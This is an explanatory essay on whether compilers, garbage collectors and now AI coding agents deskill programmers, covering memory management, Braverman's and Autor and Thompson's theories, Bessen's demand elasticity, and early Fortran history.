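# Deskilling and Automation in Programming: What Compilers and Garbage Collection Suggest About AI

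## What compilers and garbage collectors took over from programmers

Since the 1950s, programmers have handed a growing part of their work to other programs. A compiler translates code written in a high-level language, such as Fortran or Java, into instructions a processor can carry out. A garbage collector finds memory that a running program can no longer reach and releases it for reuse. Programmers once did both jobs by hand, and doing them well was a large part of the craft. Engineers call such tools and languages abstraction layers because they let people state a task without handling the details beneath it. Sociologists, historians and programmers themselves have argued since the 1970s over whether these layers reduced the skill programming requires.

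The argument has come back because of AI coding agents, systems that write, run and correct code over many steps from instructions in ordinary language. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Both companies sell AI and adopted it early, so their figures are a poor guide to the rest of the industry. Nobody has measured the share across the industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) pointed out. The closest thing is a survey by the company Sonar, in which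 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers estimated that AI generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025.

Jobs at these companies are changing too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Junior roles made up a smaller share of technical hiring, and hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise and implementation.

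Optimists and pessimists about AI coding agents cite the same history of programming tools. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, traces the changes from binary code through assembly language to Fortran, COBOL, C and Java, and then to interpreted languages, and argues that the number of programmers kept growing. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, adds garbage collectors to the series and says that nobody inspects their compiler's output or audits their garbage collector. He concedes that somebody still has to catch agents' mistakes, but thinks that for some kinds of application programmers can already treat an agent's code like a compiler's output. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling*, distrusts the claim that assigning work to agents is just the natural next step. One of his readers reasonably asked whether people who write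 C++ or Python are deskilled compared with assembly programmers. Answering that requires some knowledge of what assembly programmers did.

### One list of readings, from machine code to Java

A program might receive five temperature readings, each with the number of the weather station that sent it. It stores them as a list of records, finds the highest reading, and then no longer needs the list.

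A machine-code programmer sees memory as a long row of numbered cells. Some cells hold data, and others hold the program, where each instruction is a number that combines a code for an operation (add, compare, jump) with the address of the cell to work on. The programmer picks cells 500 to 509 for the list, so that cell 500 holds the first station number, 501 its temperature, 502 the second station number and so on. Finding the hottest reading means comparing cells 501, 503, 505, 507 and 509. Many early machines lacked index registers, the parts of a processor that help it step through a series of addresses. On those machines, the program had to rewrite itself as it ran, adding 2 to the address inside its own compare instruction after each comparison. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, John Backus (1981) recalled that programmers before 1954 spent much of their effort on such difficulties.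 He noted that some instruction sets might have AND but not OR.

Mistakes at this layer are easy to make and hard to see. If the programmer adds 1 where the loop needs 2, the program compares a station number with the temperatures and treats station 714 as a reading of 714 degrees. If the programmer forgets to restore the altered instruction, the next run starts at cell 511 and uses whatever is there. Inserting an instruction in the middle of the program moves every later instruction along one cell, so each jump to one of them needs a new address. To discard the list, the programmer notes that cells 500 to 509 are free again and hopes that no other part of the program still relies on them.

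Assembly language replaces the numbers in machine code with names. The programmer writes ADD and TEMP, and a program called an assembler looks up the operation codes and works out the addresses, usually turning one line into one instruction. The programmer no longer has to renumber addresses by hand, but must still know the processor's registers and instructions, plan the loop and decide how to store the list in memory. According to Backus, many people in 1954 meant no more than this by "automatic programming".

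A compiler goes further, because one statement in a high-level language can stand for many instructions. Suppose the readings arrive in Celsius and the program wants Fahrenheit. The Fortran programmer writes the first line below, and the compiler produces something like the rest (in simplified assembly notation):

```
F = C * 1.8 + 32.0

LOAD   C      copy the Celsius value into the processor
MULT   K1     multiply it by the constant 1.8
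ADD    K2     add the constant 32.0
STORE  F      copy the result back to memory
```

To translate a formula, the compiler first splits the text into names, numbers and operators. It then works out the formula's structure (the multiplication comes before the addition), gives each variable and constant a place in memory, and writes out the instructions. A good compiler also improves these instructions, for example by keeping a value in the processor when the next instruction uses it again. Backus and his colleagues at IBM thought designing the language was easy and this translation was the hard part of their project. They promised that Fortran could apply coding techniques which a human coder would have "neither the time nor inclination to derive or apply".

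They wanted it to remove much of the bookkeeping and repetitive planning of hand coding, and to enable engineers and scientists to write their own programs. The first aim concerns what programmers do each day and the second concerns who gets to program, and a tool might achieve either without the other.

To store the list of readings, the Fortran programmer declares a table of five temperatures and writes a loop over it. The programmer no longer handles index registers or self-altering instructions, but still has to choose the size of the table. Early Fortran fixed all storage before the program started, so the programmer had to know the largest number of readings in advance, and a sixth reading could overwrite whatever the compiler had placed next to the table. The program also could not discard the list. A programmer short of memory could only tell the compiler to put two tables in the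 same cells, and then had to make sure that the program never needed both at once.

### Memory by hand

Fixed storage doesn't work well when the amount of data isn't known in advance. C, a language from the early 1970s, lets a program reserve memory while it runs. The programmer calls `malloc` to reserve a block of memory and `free` to release it. This is called manual memory management, because the programmer decides in the code when to reserve and release each block. Each reading now gets its own block, which holds the station number, the temperature and the address of the next block in the list. When the program has finished with the list, it must free every block exactly once and must not read or write to a block after freeing it. Programmers break this rule in three well-known ways.

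A leak happens when the programmer forgets to call `free` before clearing the variable that holds the first record's address. The five records then stay reserved until the program ends, because it has no way to find their addresses and release them. On a typical modern machine each record takes 24 bytes, so the leak wastes 120 bytes, which nobody would notice in a program that runs once. A server that builds such a list a thousand times a second loses about 10 gigabytes a day.

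A use after free occurs when a program uses a memory address after freeing the memory there. For example, a program might save the address of the hottest record, free all five records, and later print the temperature at the saved address. If nothing has reused the memory, the program prints the right number and testing doesn't reveal the bug. If those bytes now hold a customer's name, the program prints the letters as a temperature or, worse, writes a new temperature over the name. Attackers exploit this error because choosing what goes into the reused memory can sometimes let them take control of the program.

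A double free usually happens because two parts of a program are each written as though they alone owned a block of memory, so both free it. The memory system may then record the block as free twice and give it to two unrelated requests, whose data overwrite each other. Many current systems catch the simplest cases and stop the program.

Freeing memory eagerly prevents most leaks but leads to the other two errors, while never freeing it avoids those errors but leaks everything. To free memory at the right time, the programmer must know which other parts of the program hold the same address and whether they will use it again, and no single line of code shows that. In Rust, a newer language, the compiler checks that the programmer has got this right. *Garbage Collection Makes Rust Easier to Use* (Coblenz, Mazurek and Hicks, 2022) explains that a variable owns each value, that other parts of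 the program may borrow a reference to it for a limited time, and that the program releases the memory when the owner's lifetime ends. The compiler rejects code in which a reference could outlast the thing it refers to, so the programmer still has to work out which variable owns each value, but must do so before the program runs.

In Java the programmer creates the records, uses them and then stops referring to them, and the garbage collector can then free their memory. Ordinary Java code has no statement for releasing memory, so the programmer can't free a record twice or too early.

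### Marking and sweeping

John McCarthy (1960) described the first garbage collector in the paper that introduced Lisp, a language for computing with symbols whose programs constantly create and discard lists. Goodman notes in *Origins of Garbage Collection* that McCarthy gave it little more than a page. Programmers now call the method mark-and-sweep, and an example with five objects is enough to show how it works.

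The five readings, A, B, C, D and E, each hold the address of the next. The program has two variables, `list`, which points to A, and `hottest`, which points to D. The sensor that produced C turns out to have been faulty, so the program drops C from the list by linking B directly to D.

```
Before

  list --> A --> B --> C --> D --> E
                             ^
                 hottest ----+

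After

  list --> A --> B --------> D --> E
                             ^
                       C ----+
                             |
                 hottest ----+
```

Record C is still in memory and still points to D, but the program can no longer reach C by following addresses from any variable. In the C language, this would be a leak unless the programmer remembered to free the record. A mark-and-sweep collector handles it as follows.

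1. It does nothing at first. McCarthy's system kept a list of free cells and began a collection only when the program wanted a new cell and that list was empty.
2. It marks what it can reach from `list`: A, then B, then D, then E, where the chain stops.
3. It turns to `hottest` and arrives at D, which already bears a mark, so it goes no further. Without this rule it would trace shared parts again and again, and in a ring of objects it would never stop.
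4. It sweeps through the whole storage area from end to end, ignoring the links. It erases the marks on A, B, D and E, ready for the next collection. C has no mark, so C goes back on the list of free cells.

McCarthy used the sign of the machine word as the mark. A negative sign meant the word had been reached, and the sweep made it positive again. (A word that held an ordinary negative number would have come out with the wrong sign, so the trick needed some care.) A fixed set of "base registers" served as his variables, but the logic is the same. An abandoned word, he wrote, "can no longer be found by any possible program", so releasing it cannot do harm. The collector checks whether anything can still reach an object, which a machine can determine without information about what the program is for or what it will do next. C programmers have to work out whether anything still needs the object.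 The collector also handles rings of objects. If record C and another abandoned record pointed at each other, neither would get a mark and the sweep would take both. Coblenz and colleagues note that programmers have to manage such rings by hand under reference counting, a rival method that keeps an object for as long as anything points to it.

A garbage collector keeps any data the program can still reach, even if the program will never use it again. If a Java program adds every reading to a history table that nobody ever consults, the collector keeps all of them, and memory fills up much as it would with a leak in C. Programmers call this kind of tool a leaky abstraction because its hidden details sometimes affect the user, who must then understand them.

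Automatic collection also slowed programs down. McCarthy thought his method more convenient than having the programmer track and erase unwanted lists, but each collection took several seconds. It had to recover at least several thousand words of memory, or the program would spend most of its time collecting. Most early algorithms stopped all other computation during a collection, which Bobrow, in *Storage Management in LISP*, called untenable for programs that must respond to events in real time. McCarthy's group already called the method "garbage collection" among themselves, but his paper did not use the name. In a later footnote, he admitted that he had "chickened out" of printing it.

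### What "deskilling" can refer to

Much of what a programmer had to know to use cell 500 was no longer necessary for writing the Java program. Whether that amounts to deskilling depends on what the word means. It can refer to several quite different events, and people who cite compilers as a precedent often shift from one to another.

The skill floor is the least skill a person needs to produce acceptable work of a given kind. It has clearly dropped for the list-of-readings program. A student in a first Java course can write it without ever having heard of an index register. But the floor depends on the kind of work, and someone who writes the memory system underneath Java gets no help from Java's garbage collector. The current question is whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work, which Anthropic raised with data on about 400,000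 sessions of its coding agent.

Job deskilling is a fall in the skill a job requires, regardless of how skilled the person holding it is. The mix of skills can change without the overall level falling. Wilmers and colleagues find managers asking for more judgment and less implementation, but that alone does not show whether the job has become more or less skilled.

Skill loss happens to a person when an ability they once had declines through lack of practice. In The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow*, an engineer who had come to rely on AI finds that his ability to write code by hand has withered. Skill loss can also be harmless. The blogger Vivian Voss remarks that garbage collection ended the manual sweeping of memory and that nobody has asked for that work back, and she distinguishes losing a convenience from losing a capacity. It is hard to know in advance which of the two is being lost.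 Communications of the ACM's *The Last Solo Programmers* warns that skills often disappear faster than their relevance in working systems, citing the COBOL code still in production.

Missed learning looks like skill loss from outside, but it happens to newcomers, who fail to acquire a skill because a tool does the work that used to teach it. *The Great Developer Reset and AI Brainrot* (2026), a blog post, argues that older developers hand over tasks they had already mastered, while younger ones hand over tasks they never learned. The post relies on a finding that the youngest group uses AI most and scores lowest on critical thinking, but age could explain both. Newcomers could still plausibly miss learning if they ask colleagues fewer questions. When Anthropic asked its own engineers about their work, one said that junior colleagues came with questions less often because people now take them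 to Claude first. A newcomer may not know what there was to learn, whereas an engineer who has lost a skill can at least recall that it existed and perhaps practise it again.

Democratisation means that people who could not previously do a kind of work begin to do it, whether or not they join the occupation. The engineers and scientists Backus had in mind would mostly have remained engineers and scientists. O'Reilly says BASIC, a simple language that many people first took for a toy, opened programming to children and to entrepreneurs working in garages. Some of them presumably went on to program for a living.

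These things can move in opposite directions. O'Reilly's example is the web. Anyone could put up a simple site with very little skill, and tools such as WordPress later removed the need to write code at all. Yet successful websites became more complex, and the work split into separate specialities for what the visitor sees and what runs on the server. He offers no measurements, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose ten professionals build all the websites in a town, mostly plain pages, and their work rates 4 on a difficulty scale. A new tool lowers the difficulty of plain pages to 1, and ninety shopkeepers start making their own. Nobody now pays a professional for a plain page, so the ten move on to online shops with payments and stock control, which rate 6.

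The minimum skill needed to make a plain page has fallen from 4 to 1, while the average difficulty of a professional's job has risen from 4 to 6. Across all hundred people who now make websites, the average difficulty has dropped to 1.5. Professionals interviewed by a researcher will say that their work has become more demanding, even though most websites in a sample will be ones a beginner could make. Employment statistics that count people by occupation will not count the ninety shopkeepers as people who make websites.

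## Economic theory of when automation raises or lowers the skill a job needs

In the invented town, the professionals' work became harder because the new tool took over their plain pages. If the tool had built online shops instead, the professionals would have been left with the plain pages, which anyone could learn to make. Two theories try to explain when to expect each outcome. A Marxist former metalworker published one in 1974, and two MIT economists published the other in 2025.

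### Braverman: paying less for the same work

Braverman (1974), in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, argued that employers, not machines, take the skill out of work. He started from Charles Babbage's 1832 remark about pin factories. A craftsman who makes the whole pin must be skilled enough for the hardest step, so the employer pays the craftsman's rate even for the hours spent on steps that a child could do. If the employer gives each step to a different person, he pays only for the skill that step needs. On Babbage's figures, employing only all-round craftsmen would have more than doubled a factory's labour costs, even if they worked just as fast.

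The engineer Frederick Taylor applied this to work that seemed impossible to split. A machinist at a lathe relied on experience to weigh twelve variables, such as the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut. Taylor ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests over 26 years, condensed the results into a special slide rule, and had machinists follow instructions worked out with it. He wanted men "of smaller calibre and attainments, and who are therefore cheaper" to run almost all the machines. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, in which managers collect what the workers know, do the planning, and hand back tasks that workers can do without understanding them.

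Braverman thought the same had happened in computing. In the 1940s and early 1950s, a worker in a punched-card office ran every machine and wired the panels that programmed them. When computers arrived, employers divided the work among systems analysts, programmers, console operators and keypunch operators, each with their own rate of pay. At first, the analyst who designed a system usually programmed it too. Managers then found that much of the programming was routine and gave that part to coders, who needed only a few months' training. Braverman wrote that most programmers had sunk to this level, though he gave no count. The sociologist Philip Kraft took up the claim in a 1977 study of programmers.

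A coder who translates a finished plan into machine instructions does much the same job as a compiler, but it isn't obvious what the theory implies when a compiler takes over that job. Braverman believed that machines tend to reunite work that employers have split. For example, one machine now performs all the steps of pin-making, and a computer does something similar for office records. But he expected employers to divide the work again, because workers who know less cost less. A compiler might therefore let one person do both the planning and the coding, or it might let a manager hire someone cheaper to write the Fortran. Braverman's theory suggests the second outcome is more likely, although the compiler makes both possible.

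Braverman predicted that work would polarise, with a few people planning and understanding more while most understood less. He therefore distrusted figures for average skill, and compared anyone who relied on them to a statistician with one foot in fire and the other in ice water who reports being comfortable on average. People often summarise him as saying that work gets steadily simpler for everyone, but Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) argues that he thought this too simple.

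In the introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book, John Bellamy Foster lists the usual objections: that Braverman neglected reskilling, that he left out workers' resistance, and that Taylor's methods were only one stage in the history of management. The theory is also hard to test. If skilled jobs multiply after a new tool arrives, a defender can classify them as planning jobs. Refuting the theory would require a large, ordinary occupation whose members became more skilled and better paid as machines took over their routine work.

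### Autor and Thompson: a job as a bundle of tasks

*Expertise*, a 2025 paper by Autor and Thompson, offers a theory in which automation can raise or lower the skill a job needs. Each task has a number, *t*, for the expertise it requires. Tasks that anyone can do, such as greeting a customer, score zero or less, and the hardest task in the economy scores 1. Each worker has a level of expertise, *e*, between 0 and 1.

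1. A worker can do a task if *e* ≥ *t*. An expert can do everything a novice can do, and a novice can't do the expert's harder tasks.
2. A job is a bundle of tasks, and everyone who holds the job must be able to do every task in it that machines don't do.
3. Machines take over tasks from the bottom up. At any moment they do all the tasks between 0 and some level *I*, and *I* rises over time. The tasks that anyone can do stay with people.
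4. Workers take the best-paid job they qualify for, and the supply of expertise is fixed.
5. When an occupation becomes more productive, its share of the economy's output grows.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. Under it, the hardest task in a job, *h*, sets the minimum skill the job requires, however little time that task takes.

In a job with *h* = 0.6, machines take over more of the tasks as *I* climbs from 0.1 to 0.5. Workers spend the freed time on the remaining tasks, so each produces more. Nobody new qualifies, because the floor is still 0.6, and pay rises. When *I* reaches 0.6, machines take over the last expert task. Anyone can now do what remains, so people move in from other unskilled jobs. Employment jumps and pay immediately falls to the unskilled level. Employment then slowly declines as machines improve other jobs more. In this model, automation always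 increases total output but always leaves somebody worse off. Pay rises right up to the drop, a point the paper does not dwell on, so workers can't tell from a long run of raises whether the drop is near.

Autor and Thompson summarise their theory as two opposite effects. Removing a job's expert tasks admits more workers and lowers pay, while removing its inexpert tasks raises pay and shrinks the pool of qualified workers. In their model, though, the pool shrinks only relative to the jobs that have just opened up to everyone. Nobody who qualified before stops qualifying when a machine takes over an easy task, and the model keeps employment in that job constant. For the pool to shrink in absolute terms, something else has to happen, such as the employer adding harder tasks to fill the freed time.

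The number of tasks in a job affects pay and employment separately from the difficulty of those tasks. Suppose bookkeeping clerks start to answer payroll queries as well, and the queries are no harder than the rest of their work. Employers then want more hours of clerks' time at any given rate of pay, and this rise in demand increases both pay and employment. Harder tasks reduce supply instead, because fewer people can do the job at any given rate, so pay rises and employment falls. When pay rises, the change in employment is therefore a rough sign of whether a job has gained tasks or its tasks have become harder. The model itself doesn't include new tasks, and this part of the argument comes from earlier work on automation.

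### The test on 303 occupations

Testing this requires a measure of expertise, and Braverman had already shown how misleading such a measure can be. In the 1930s Alba Edwards, an official at the US Census Bureau, moved labourers who tended machines into a new class, later called "semiskilled". A truck driver therefore counted as more skilled than a man who could harness and manage a team of horses. As industry mechanised, the official figures showed the workforce growing more skilled, regardless of what the workers could do.

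Autor and Thompson measure expertise from the words in official job descriptions. Specialists coin short words for things they often discuss and other people rarely mention, so a task description full of rare words from one subject probably describes expert work. They took word frequencies from a guide for teachers based on 60,000 samples of text, in which "luminance" is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". A task's score is the average over its words, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks. The method makes some mistakes, which they partly correct for. "Mop" looks like an expert word because it is uncommon, while executives score low because their descriptions are full of phrases like "improve efficiency". Still, the scores track pay. An occupation one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 16 log points more in 1980 and about 31 log points (roughly 36%)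 more in 2018.

They then compared the US government's task lists for 1977 and 2018. Because the later list words almost everything differently, they used a language model to measure how similar tasks were in meaning, and counted two tasks as the same if they were similar enough. They counted unmatched tasks from 1977 as removed and unmatched tasks from 2018 as added. This matching is delicate. For example, file clerks lost the task of entering data on cards with a keypunch and gained the task of putting data into computer systems, which a sceptic might call the same task with a new machine.

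Across 303 occupations, pay and employment changed between 1980 and 2018 as the theory predicts. Relative pay fell in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, and rose in those that gained expert tasks or lost inexpert ones. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with about 18% higher pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation with about 5% lower employment. A 10% increase in the number of tasks was associated with about 3% higher pay and 14% higher employment, which fits the idea that extra tasks act like extra demand.

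Bookkeeping clerks and stock clerks illustrate the pattern. Computers took over much of the routine work of both. Bookkeeping clerks stopped recording transactions and reconciling bank statements by hand, but still handled the problems that needed accounting knowledge. Stock clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and checking goods against specifications, but still counted, weighed and shelved goods.

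| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. The stock clerks earned more in 1980 but about a third less by 2018. Thompson gives a more familiar example in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Taxi drivers once needed detailed knowledge of local streets. After GPS supplied it, there were many more drivers and they earned less.

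The stock clerks fit Braverman's theory well, but the bookkeepers are hard for it to explain. More than a million ordinary office workers are too many to count as a planning elite, and their pay rose by 39% while computers took over their routine work. Braverman could fairly reply that half a million of these bookkeeping jobs disappeared, and ask what the people who would have held them do now.

These results call for caution because changes in expertise, taken alone, account for only about 4% of the variation between occupations in pay growth and about 2% of the variation in employment growth. Other things also happened to these occupations over the four decades, such as the spread of large warehouses, which might explain much of the growth in stock clerks.

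Autor and Thompson try to get closer to cause and effect by looking at routine tasks, which made up half of all tasks in 1977 and a third in 2018. For each occupation, they worked out how its expertise would have changed if every routine task had vanished. That prediction matched changes in pay, which fell where the routine tasks had needed more expertise than the job's other tasks and rose where they had needed less. It did not reliably match employment until they dropped four occupations: telephone operators, office machine operators, and two groups of factory machine operators. Employment in all four had collapsed, largely because of automation and foreign trade. Autor and Thompson say these cases run counter to their model, in which some work always remains for people. That seems right, but it means the theory is weakest when a machine can do nearly the whole job. They call their evidence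 illustrative rather than definitive.

### Taking memory out of a programmer's job

An example with invented numbers shows how the model applies to garbage collection. Suppose a programmer's job has four tasks that take equal time: writing routine code (*t* = 0.4), tracing faults (0.6), designing the program (0.7) and releasing memory. There are 1,000 workers, with expertise spread evenly from 0 to 1, so 300 can do a task at 0.7 and 100 can do one at 0.9. A garbage collector then takes over releasing memory.

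If releasing memory was the hardest task, at 0.9, automating it lowers the skill floor from 0.9 to 0.7. Three times as many people can now do the job, and the original 100 lose the scarcity that kept their pay up. If it was a middling task, at 0.5, the floor stays at 0.7. The same 300 people qualify, and each has a quarter of the week free for better-paid work.

| | Releasing memory was hardest (0.9) | Releasing memory was middling (0.5) |
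|---|---|---|
| Skill floor | 0.9 → 0.7 | 0.7 → 0.7 |
| People who qualify | 100 → 300 | 300 → 300 |
| Average expertise of the tasks | 0.65 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.57 |
| Pay, according to the model | falls | rises |

The job that remains is the same in both columns, so someone who studied only today's Java programmers couldn't tell which column they came from. That depends on how hard releasing memory was for C programmers compared with the rest of their work, which probably differed between a payroll system and an operating system.

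In the model, pay depends on a job's hardest task, but Autor and Thompson test it using the average expertise of the job's tasks, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose releasing memory had scored 0.65 in the example. Removing it would lower the average from 0.59 to 0.57, so they would expect lower pay. But the hardest task would still score 0.7, so the model would predict higher pay. The model and the test give opposite answers whenever the removed task is harder than average but not the hardest, as releasing memory could easily have been.

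### How much more software people want

So far the example has ignored how much software people buy. When programmers work faster software gets cheaper, and what happens to their jobs depends on how strongly buyers respond. The economist James Bessen has made the general argument. In Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, *A* is the output of one worker, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of the product. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of labour, so *p* = *w*/*A*. If people buy the quantity *D*(*p*) at that price, the number of workers needed is

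*L* = *D*(*p*) / *A*.

Suppose output per worker rises by 1%, so each unit needs 1% less labour and costs 1% less. Sales then rise by ε percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, and employment changes by about ε − 1 percent. Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

In American cotton mills, output per worker rose almost thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so the mills needed more workers. Demand later became less responsive to price, and the same kind of technical progress that had added jobs for decades began to remove them. Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, put the price elasticity of demand for cotton at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. His explanation is that people buy for the most valuable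 uses first. Someone with one set of clothes will buy a second when cloth gets cheaper, and later perhaps curtains, but eventually runs out of uses for cloth.

In the programming example, the garbage collector frees a quarter of each programmer's time, so output per programmer rises by a third. If everyone who qualified already worked as a programmer and pay has not yet changed, the number of programmers employers want depends on the elasticity.

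| | Releasing memory was hardest | Releasing memory was middling |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs before | 100 | 300 |
| Jobs afterwards if ε = 0.5 | 87 | 260 |
| Jobs afterwards if ε = 2 | 133 | 400 |
| People who qualify afterwards | 300 | 300 |

If releasing memory was a task of middling difficulty, the effect of automating it on pay depends on the elasticity of demand, ε. With ε = 2, employers want 400 programmers and can find only 300, so they bid up pay. With ε = 0.5, they want only 260, and the other 40 must accept lower pay or leave. The model's prediction that removing easier tasks raises pay therefore depends on elastic demand, which Autor and Thompson assume throughout. They concede that bookkeeping jobs may have declined simply because businesses wanted only so much bookkeeping.

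If releasing memory was the hardest task, strong demand softens the blow but doesn't usually prevent it. Even with ε = 2 there are 300 qualified people for 133 jobs at the old pay. Pay falls, software gets cheaper still, and employment rises further. For demand to absorb all 300 people at the old pay, the elasticity would have to be about 4.8. Of the industries Bessen studied, only cars in their earliest years exceeded that. (The real hurdle would be lower, since many of the newly qualified would stay in the jobs they already have.)

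Bessen gives no elasticity for software. His rule of thumb is that demand is likely to be elastic where a technology meets large unmet needs. Early computing probably fits, since many offices and laboratories had uses for programs that nobody could afford to write. In *Automation and Jobs*, he also predicts that computer technology should bring relatively more job growth outside manufacturing, because manufacturing markets have saturated. But strong demand for software need not mean strong demand for programmers. In the invented town, the shopkeepers made many of the new web pages themselves.

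Bessen also limits the argument to automation that leaves people some of the work. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he finds only one, elevator operator, that disappeared mainly because of automation. He expected AI to automate most jobs only in part for the next ten or twenty years. If a machine does the whole job, rising demand for the product doesn't create jobs making it. AI coding agents might come close to doing a programmer's whole job, which garbage collectors never did.

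### What the model leaves out

Autor and Thompson put all skill on one scale, so that anyone who can do a task at 0.9 can also do every task below it. Programmers' skills don't seem to fit on one scale. One programmer may be excellent at tracking who owns each block of memory but bad at finding out what an accounts department needs, while a colleague has the opposite strengths. Garbage collection lets the colleague do the job and makes the first programmer less valuable. The job now needs a different skill, but it's not clear that it needs less skill. Autor and Thompson say that a single scale keeps the model tractable, and that versions with several kinds of skill would need a partial ordering, in which some workers can't be ranked against each other.

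The model also takes each bundle as given. Braverman would say that this leaves out the most important part, since employers decide what goes into a job. After garbage collection, an employer in the example could hire a designer to work at 0.7 and give the routine code to somebody else at 0.4, a job for which 600 of the 1,000 people qualify. Autor and Thompson don't model why tasks stay together, but they suggest that separating them is often inefficient because information would have to be passed on. For example, employees file their own travel claims because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

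Releasing memory by hand is hard to separate from the rest of programming. The person who wrote the code knows which other parts of the program still use a block of memory, and explaining this to a lower-paid colleague might take longer than freeing the block. A manager following Taylor's methods would have struggled to give this task to someone else, so a tool that removed it altogether could change the job in a way that reorganising the work could not. Braverman's theory is more convincing for routine coding from a detailed plan, which is easier to hand over.

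The model also assumes that once a machine does a task, the expertise for it is "no longer needed anywhere in the economy". This fits poorly with leaky abstractions. Someone has to write the garbage collector, and a Java programmer whose history table fills the memory has to understand what the collector keeps and why. If every programmer must handle such failures alone, the minimum skill the job needs hardly falls, even if they happen only twice a year, whereas a team that can call on one specialist needs less skill from everyone else. The outcome depends on how often programmers run into the hidden details and whether they can get help from someone who understands them.

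Finally, the model treats each worker's expertise as fixed, so it covers job deskilling but not skill loss or missed learning. This matters most in the case that looks best for workers, where a tool removes the easier tasks and pay rises. Employers often give those tasks to beginners. If people reached an expertise level of 0.7 by first spending a few years at 0.4 and 0.5, a tool that does the easy work would raise the pay of today's programmers and leave fewer people able to replace them.

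## Records from the first compilers, 1954 to 1970

In 1954 the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took a quarter to half of the computer's time. If a centre paid $50 for programmers and $50 for the machine, debugging used $12.50 to $25 of the machine's share. Programming and debugging could account for up to three quarters of the total cost, and that proportion would rise as computers got cheaper. Backus gives this as one of his main reasons for proposing Fortran to his manager at IBM in late 1953.

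His group's *Preliminary Report* (1954) broke down the cost of solving an average problem. Analysis and programming, which presumably meant deciding how to solve the problem, made up less than 25% of the cost. Paying people to code and debug made up more than 25%, machine time for debugging about 25%, and running the finished program about 25%. The group thought Fortran "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and so more than halve the cost. In Braverman's terms, IBM proposed to automate the coder's work but not the planner's.

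### The priesthood and its reasons

Programmers had heard such promises before. The "automatic programming" systems of the early 1950s made computers five or ten times slower, mostly because the machines had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic (calculation with numbers of widely differing sizes), so the systems had to perform it with long subroutines. Promoters sometimes claimed that the systems understood what the user wanted almost as a person would, but buyers found clumsy programs for clerical tasks, full of exceptions.

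Many programmers went further and doubted that any such system could work. Backus, in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, calls them a priesthood. They welcomed simple aids for their own drudgery but met plans to open programming to more people with hostility and derision. They argued that writing an efficient program took invention, and that no mechanical process could invent. A 1954 paper by Brown and Carr confirms part of this. They reported that many professional users opposed even decimal numbers, because instructing the machine "could not be turned over to the uninitiated".

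The work did take ingenuity. One IBM machine of about 1948 to 1952 could store only 150 words and read much of its data from loops of punched tape. During one long calculation, an error kept appearing and disappearing, and for a long time nobody could explain it. Somebody had glued a tape into a loop with a half twist, so the machine read each number in reverse on every second pass.

Backus's best example of the priesthood's influence is a compiler for algebraic formulas that Laning and Zierler had running at MIT by January 1954. Hardly anyone wrote about it for years, which he blames on the priesthood. But the compiler ran on only one machine, which it slowed about tenfold, and Backus himself says that good systems for one-of-a-kind machines tended to stay obscure. He also warns that his impressions are biased. For years he told people that he had taken the idea of algebraic notation from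 Laning and Zierler. Then Laning sent him a copy of a letter Backus had written in 1954, which helped to show that his group had the idea independently, though later. The chairman of the session where Backus spoke about Fortran in 1978 also described resistance, admitting to having been one of those who "steadfastly" resisted algebraic languages.

### Why programmers accepted Fortran

IBM designed Fortran for its 704 computer, which had index registers and did floating-point arithmetic about ten times faster than its predecessors. With faster arithmetic, inefficiency in the rest of a program would be more noticeable. Backus's group believed programmers might reject Fortran if its programs ran at half the speed of handwritten ones, so they put most of their effort into making the compiled code fast.

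One problem for the Fortran team was how to find entries in a table quickly. A simple compiler produces code that multiplies the column number by the length of a column and adds the row number, repeating the calculation for every entry. An experienced assembly programmer notices that a loop visits the entries at regular intervals, and just adds a constant to the previous address. The Fortran compiler analysed each loop to find where it could do the same. It also moved calculations out of loops where possible, so that the program did them once instead of on every pass.

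Backus recalls in *Transcript of Presentation* that the compiler surprised even the people who wrote it. It sometimes changed a program so radically that they suspected a mistake, but when they studied the code they found that it was correct. The priesthood was right that code of this quality took invention, but wrong that a machine could not produce it, because people now had to do the inventing only once, when they wrote the compiler. The compiler took 18 person-years to write and contained about 25,000 instructions. At the end of 1954 the group told customers that it would be ready in about six months, and they kept giving the same estimate until they released it in April 1957. Alan Perlis, who led work on a rival compiler, liked to say in talks that one of his graduate students had written a version in a summer, but the rival compilers did not try to optimise the code.

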